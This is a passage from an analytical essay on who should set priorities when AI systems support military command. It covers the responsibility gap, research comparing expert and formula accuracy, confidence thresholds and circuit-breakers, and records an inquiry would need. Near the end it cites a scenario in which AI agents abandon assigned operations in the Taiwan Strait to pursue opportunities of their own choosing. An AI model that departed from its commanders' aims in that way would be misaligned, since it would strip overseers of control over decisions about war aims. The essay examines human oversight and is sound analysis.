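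The nearest military equivalent is the list of sites that air-defence interceptors protect. But the lung committee has advantages few commanders have. It faces the same kind of decision thousands of times a year, it can count the deaths, and no patient is trying to defeat the formula. A commander planning an invasion gets one attempt, against an enemy who will try to exploit any fixed rule. The consultation's suggested five-day deadline for voting on an exception would also be far too long in most battles.

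### The argument from accountability

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person controls it or can predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine.

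Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths. A programmer cannot foresee everything such a weapon will do, a commander cannot fully control it, and nobody can punish it, because it cannot suffer. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but cannot fairly bear the blame.

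As an argument about priorities, this becomes:

1. When a priority costs lives, someone must be able to answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Therefore a person must choose the priority.

The argument from accountability for reserving the choice to humans assumes that people can answer only for choices they made themselves. Armed forces reject that premise, because commanders answer for their subordinates' decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian doctrine separates responsibility, authority and accountability, which a commander has, from deciding and leading, which a commander does. Hepworth and colleagues prefer the term "meaningful human command" to the more common "meaningful human control", which they think implies overly close supervision of machines.

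Defenders of the argument can reply that delegating to a machine is different from delegating to a lieutenant. A lieutenant can also answer for a bad decision, so an inquiry can divide the blame between the lieutenant and the commander. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, accepts this difference but still argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates. An agent "has no career to end" and no guilty mind, he writes, so its share of the responsibility falls on the commander who fielded it.

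This seems right but incomplete. A commander who uses a system knowing it is unpredictable has taken a risk and can answer for it. But commanders may bear a much heavier burden for such systems than they do for people. Nichols notes that one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, whereas a thousand agents running the same model could all make the same mistake.

Reserving the choice to humans can also be unfair, because a person may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in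 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Elish argued that they took much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them without warning.

The Australian officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike and cannot audit the model behind it could end up in the same position. Requiring a human signature would close the responsibility gap only on paper, because the person named would have had no real choice. The accountability argument therefore supports a stricter rule, under which whoever answers for a strike must have had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise. If the officer on duty cannot meet those conditions, someone else should answer for it.

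Michael Santoro, a professor of management, proposes in a Modern War Institute article holding everyone in the chain accountable. An engineer who followed accepted procedures would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known failure, and an official who bought the system without checking it properly would answer for that. He thinks military justice already makes the necessary distinctions. It does distinguish between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, but a court-martial cannot normally try an engineer at a private company. Sharing responsibility among a dozen people could also give each of them an excuse, unless somebody decides in advance who answers for which part.

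### The argument from uncertainty

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022. Every decision combines a prediction about what will happen with a judgment about what matters. AI makes predictions easier to produce, and when people use two things together, making one easier to get usually makes the other more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make human judgment more important in war.

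The battery case shows how this could happen. If the brigade staff could forecast only the fight at the bridge, the commander would have little to compare it with. Once software can forecast all three fights, somebody has to decide how much a ridge matters compared with a road full of civilians.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work well where the data are good and people agree on the aim, and badly where either condition is missing. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, similarly argues that machine predictions get worse when data are scarce, as they would be in a nuclear war, or when an enemy has manipulated them. (The OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act, is the American officer John Boyd's description of how people make decisions in a conflict.) But Johnson also expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment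 to blur.

Military planning had blurred the line between prediction and decision before language models arrived. An article in E-International Relations (2022) describes "decision points", the moments in an operation when American planners expect the commander to make a key choice. Staff list these in a table called a decision support matrix, along with the response to choose if events meet certain criteria. Software that reports whether the criteria have been met is only making a prediction, but if the commander has already agreed to the response, that prediction largely determines what happens next.

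Language models go further, because they draft plans and can suggest aims. At U.S. Forces Japan, each framework that a model produced tended to put one of the headquarters' roles above the others. If this still counts as prediction, because a language model generates text that resembles what people have written, including about priorities, then predicting what a commander would value now takes little effort too, and the economic argument loses some of its force. A staff could quickly generate ten draft value judgments but still be short of people with the authority to adopt one and the knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

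Somebody has to check the drafts, which is a good reason to keep experienced commanders but a weaker reason to reserve every choice to them. Human judgment may be valuable but too slow for some decisions, and uncertainty makes human judgment worse as well.

### The case for formulas

The argument against reserving the choice to humans rests on a long series of comparisons between experts and formulas:

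1. Simple formulas usually judge at least as accurately as experts who have the same information.
2. In war, inaccurate judgments cost lives.
3. Therefore, where a formula exists, commanders should follow it.

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with a 1954 book reviewing about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would do well. He found that the formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clearly lost in 6 to 16 per cent. There was little difference in the rest.

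Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a simple formula, which adds up a few relevant factors with equal weights, often worked better than an expert's overall impression. People know well which factors matter but combine them inconsistently, so the same person may judge the same facts differently on another day.

Meehl recognised that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and usually make the predictions less accurate.

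In these studies, researchers could check the predictions against outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffended. In a dispute over priorities, no outcome can show who was right, so there is no such test of whether Eisenhower gave French lives the right weight in 1944. A formula might have forecast the casualties and the damage to the railways better than the experts did, which would have been very useful, but Meehl's research cannot show that it would have weighed one against the other better. This is the main limit on the argument, however good the formula becomes.

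It is less clear that rarity helps the human expert. Experts, like formulas, learn from past cases, and there had never been an invasion quite like Normandy. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had disagreed about intuition for years, concluded in 2009 that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only when their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. Commanders rarely have either when they set priorities for a campaign. In a study Philip Tetlock published in 2005, 284 experts made more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than most of the experts. Santoro similarly argues that if a combat situation is too new for a model with extensive data, it is hard to see why one tired operator would manage better.

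An adversary is a better reason for doubt. An enemy will study the formula and change its behaviour to defeat it, which parolees do not do, at least not on a large scale. It can also attack the data. White (2026), an official at the US Army War College, warns that false signals could trigger predictable responses from AI systems. Enemies also learn to predict commanders, but they have to study each one separately, whereas a weakness in a widely used program exposes every headquarters that relies on it. Varying the formula's choices at random would reduce the danger but make them somewhat less accurate.

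The case for formulas is therefore good for decisions that recur, have an agreed aim and produce quick feedback, such as when to send fuel or how to match interceptors to missiles. It is much weaker for choosing between the aims of a campaign. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and the same is true of evidence in its favour. For example, outperforming people at intercepting missiles does not show that a system can choose between defending a port and defending a town.

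### Where to put the human choice

If people must set priorities, but not always at the last minute, they could do so at several points.

Most current rules require a person at the moment of decision. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that this is far too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to choose. Waiting for a person to decide can also be too slow. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that it limits the whole process to human speed. In cyber defence, the article's example, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026, according to an industry tracker it cites.

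But Eisenhower had weeks to choose between railways and oil, and staffs planning a campaign usually have at least days. For most of the decisions Denzel has in mind, a person can still make the choice when it arises. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments should stay human, before AI systems become fully part of targeting. An early agreement would at least prevent the question from being settled by default because of the need for speed.

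White proposes that commanders set limits beforehand. He thinks armed forces are moving towards systems that act automatically once their confidence in a prediction passes a threshold. Commanders would choose the threshold, raising it to near certainty in a tense standoff and lowering it when missiles are already arriving. They would also install "circuit-breakers" and make restraint the default response to uncertainty. White has in mind the stock-market "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes.

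A confidence threshold looks technical, but it contains a value judgment. Suppose that failing to act against a real threat would cause a loss *M*, and acting against a false one would cause a loss *F*. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, acting is better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Setting the threshold at 50 per cent means treating a false alarm and a missed threat as equally bad. At 90 per cent a false alarm counts as nine times as bad, and at 99 per cent as 99 times as bad. This assumes that the confidence score is accurate, which it may not be if the enemy is feeding the system false data. A threshold also cannot rank one demand against another. If two threats both pass it and only one battery is available, the commander needs a second rule to decide which comes first.

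Santoro argues that the main choice belongs in the design of the system. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives and then see one. They will kill civilians if they shoot too readily, but they may die if they hesitate. He argues that doctrine and political leaders should settle the balance between these errors in advance, instead of leaving it to a frightened soldier. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong but would not overrule individual decisions.

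This would make decisions more consistent, and it would move some of the blame away from soldiers who have seconds to act. But Santoro's case against last-minute overrides assumes that the operator has no information the system lacks. At Minab, anyone who looked up the school's website would have found information missing from the targeting database. People are most useful as a check when they have a separate source of information and time to use it.

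Annett and Giordano also want to build the commander's priorities into the software, but let them adjust to circumstances. Long-term aims and legal limits would stay fairly constant, and weights would control how freely the system could respond to fast-changing local conditions. They describe no trial of the idea. Turning a commander's written intent into those weights would be the difficult part, and whoever did it would be making many of the choices.

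Nichols would give agents their commander's intent and let them carry it out, even when they lose contact. He proposes year-long trials in which each officer leads a unit of agents with a human staff of ten, including a lawyer and a specialist who certifies the software. The trials would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force. His experience comes from a hobby project in his basement, and he admits that he alone audits it.

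James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College goes much further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He expects AI to match people at every cognitive task by 2035 at the latest, and thinks any country that then keeps people involved in the opening battles will lose. People would still decide whether to start a war, but after that their only order would be the commander's intent, which might run to tens of thousands of pages.

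A commander reading at two minutes a page would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to read 30,000 pages. Most commanders would approve the document without reading it, and Lacey expects AI to help write it. He also imagines agents that abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait because they find better opportunities elsewhere. That is a choice between war aims, which a general would normally expect to discuss with the president. Such battles may be too fast for people to direct, as Lacey argues, but his proposal would leave people in command mostly in name unless the order clearly ranked the main aims and listed the decisions the agents could not make.

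### What an inquiry could find out

Each arrangement would leave different evidence for an investigator.

| Where people choose | Records an inquiry would need | What it could establish | What it might be unable to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of decision | The options on the screen and the commander's reasons | Who chose, and what they knew | Which options the software had already removed |
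| In limits set beforehand | The limits, who approved them and when the system reached them | Whether the system stayed within them | Why it took one permitted action before another |
| In system design | The weights, test results and software versions | Whose value judgments the system applied | Whether the commander understood them |
| In intent given to agents | The order, the agents' instructions to one another and any human interventions | What the commander asked for | Whether the outcome followed from the order or from an agent's reading of it |

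Nichols wants his trial units to keep most of the records in the last row, along with the version of each model. That would be a large improvement on the Hamlet Evaluation System, whose unrounded scores nobody saved. But a complete record may still be hard to interpret. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that when a system starts to rely on its own earlier outputs, the result can become difficult to attribute to anyone. An investigator might find 10,000 messages between agents, each reasonable in light of the one before.

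Logs do not record why a person accepted a recommendation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that political choices hidden inside software break the chain of accountability, and propose that officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions for others to examine. Such a note would be most useful if the commander also named the demand they ranked second and explained why it had to wait. Writing it would take a few minutes, which is too long during a missile raid but not when someone is setting the weights, the threshold or the intent.

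An inquiry into how the United States allocates donor lungs could start with the published weights and the public consultation. Armed forces could keep a similar record in secret and let an outside investigator read it to find out whether anyone had made the choice.
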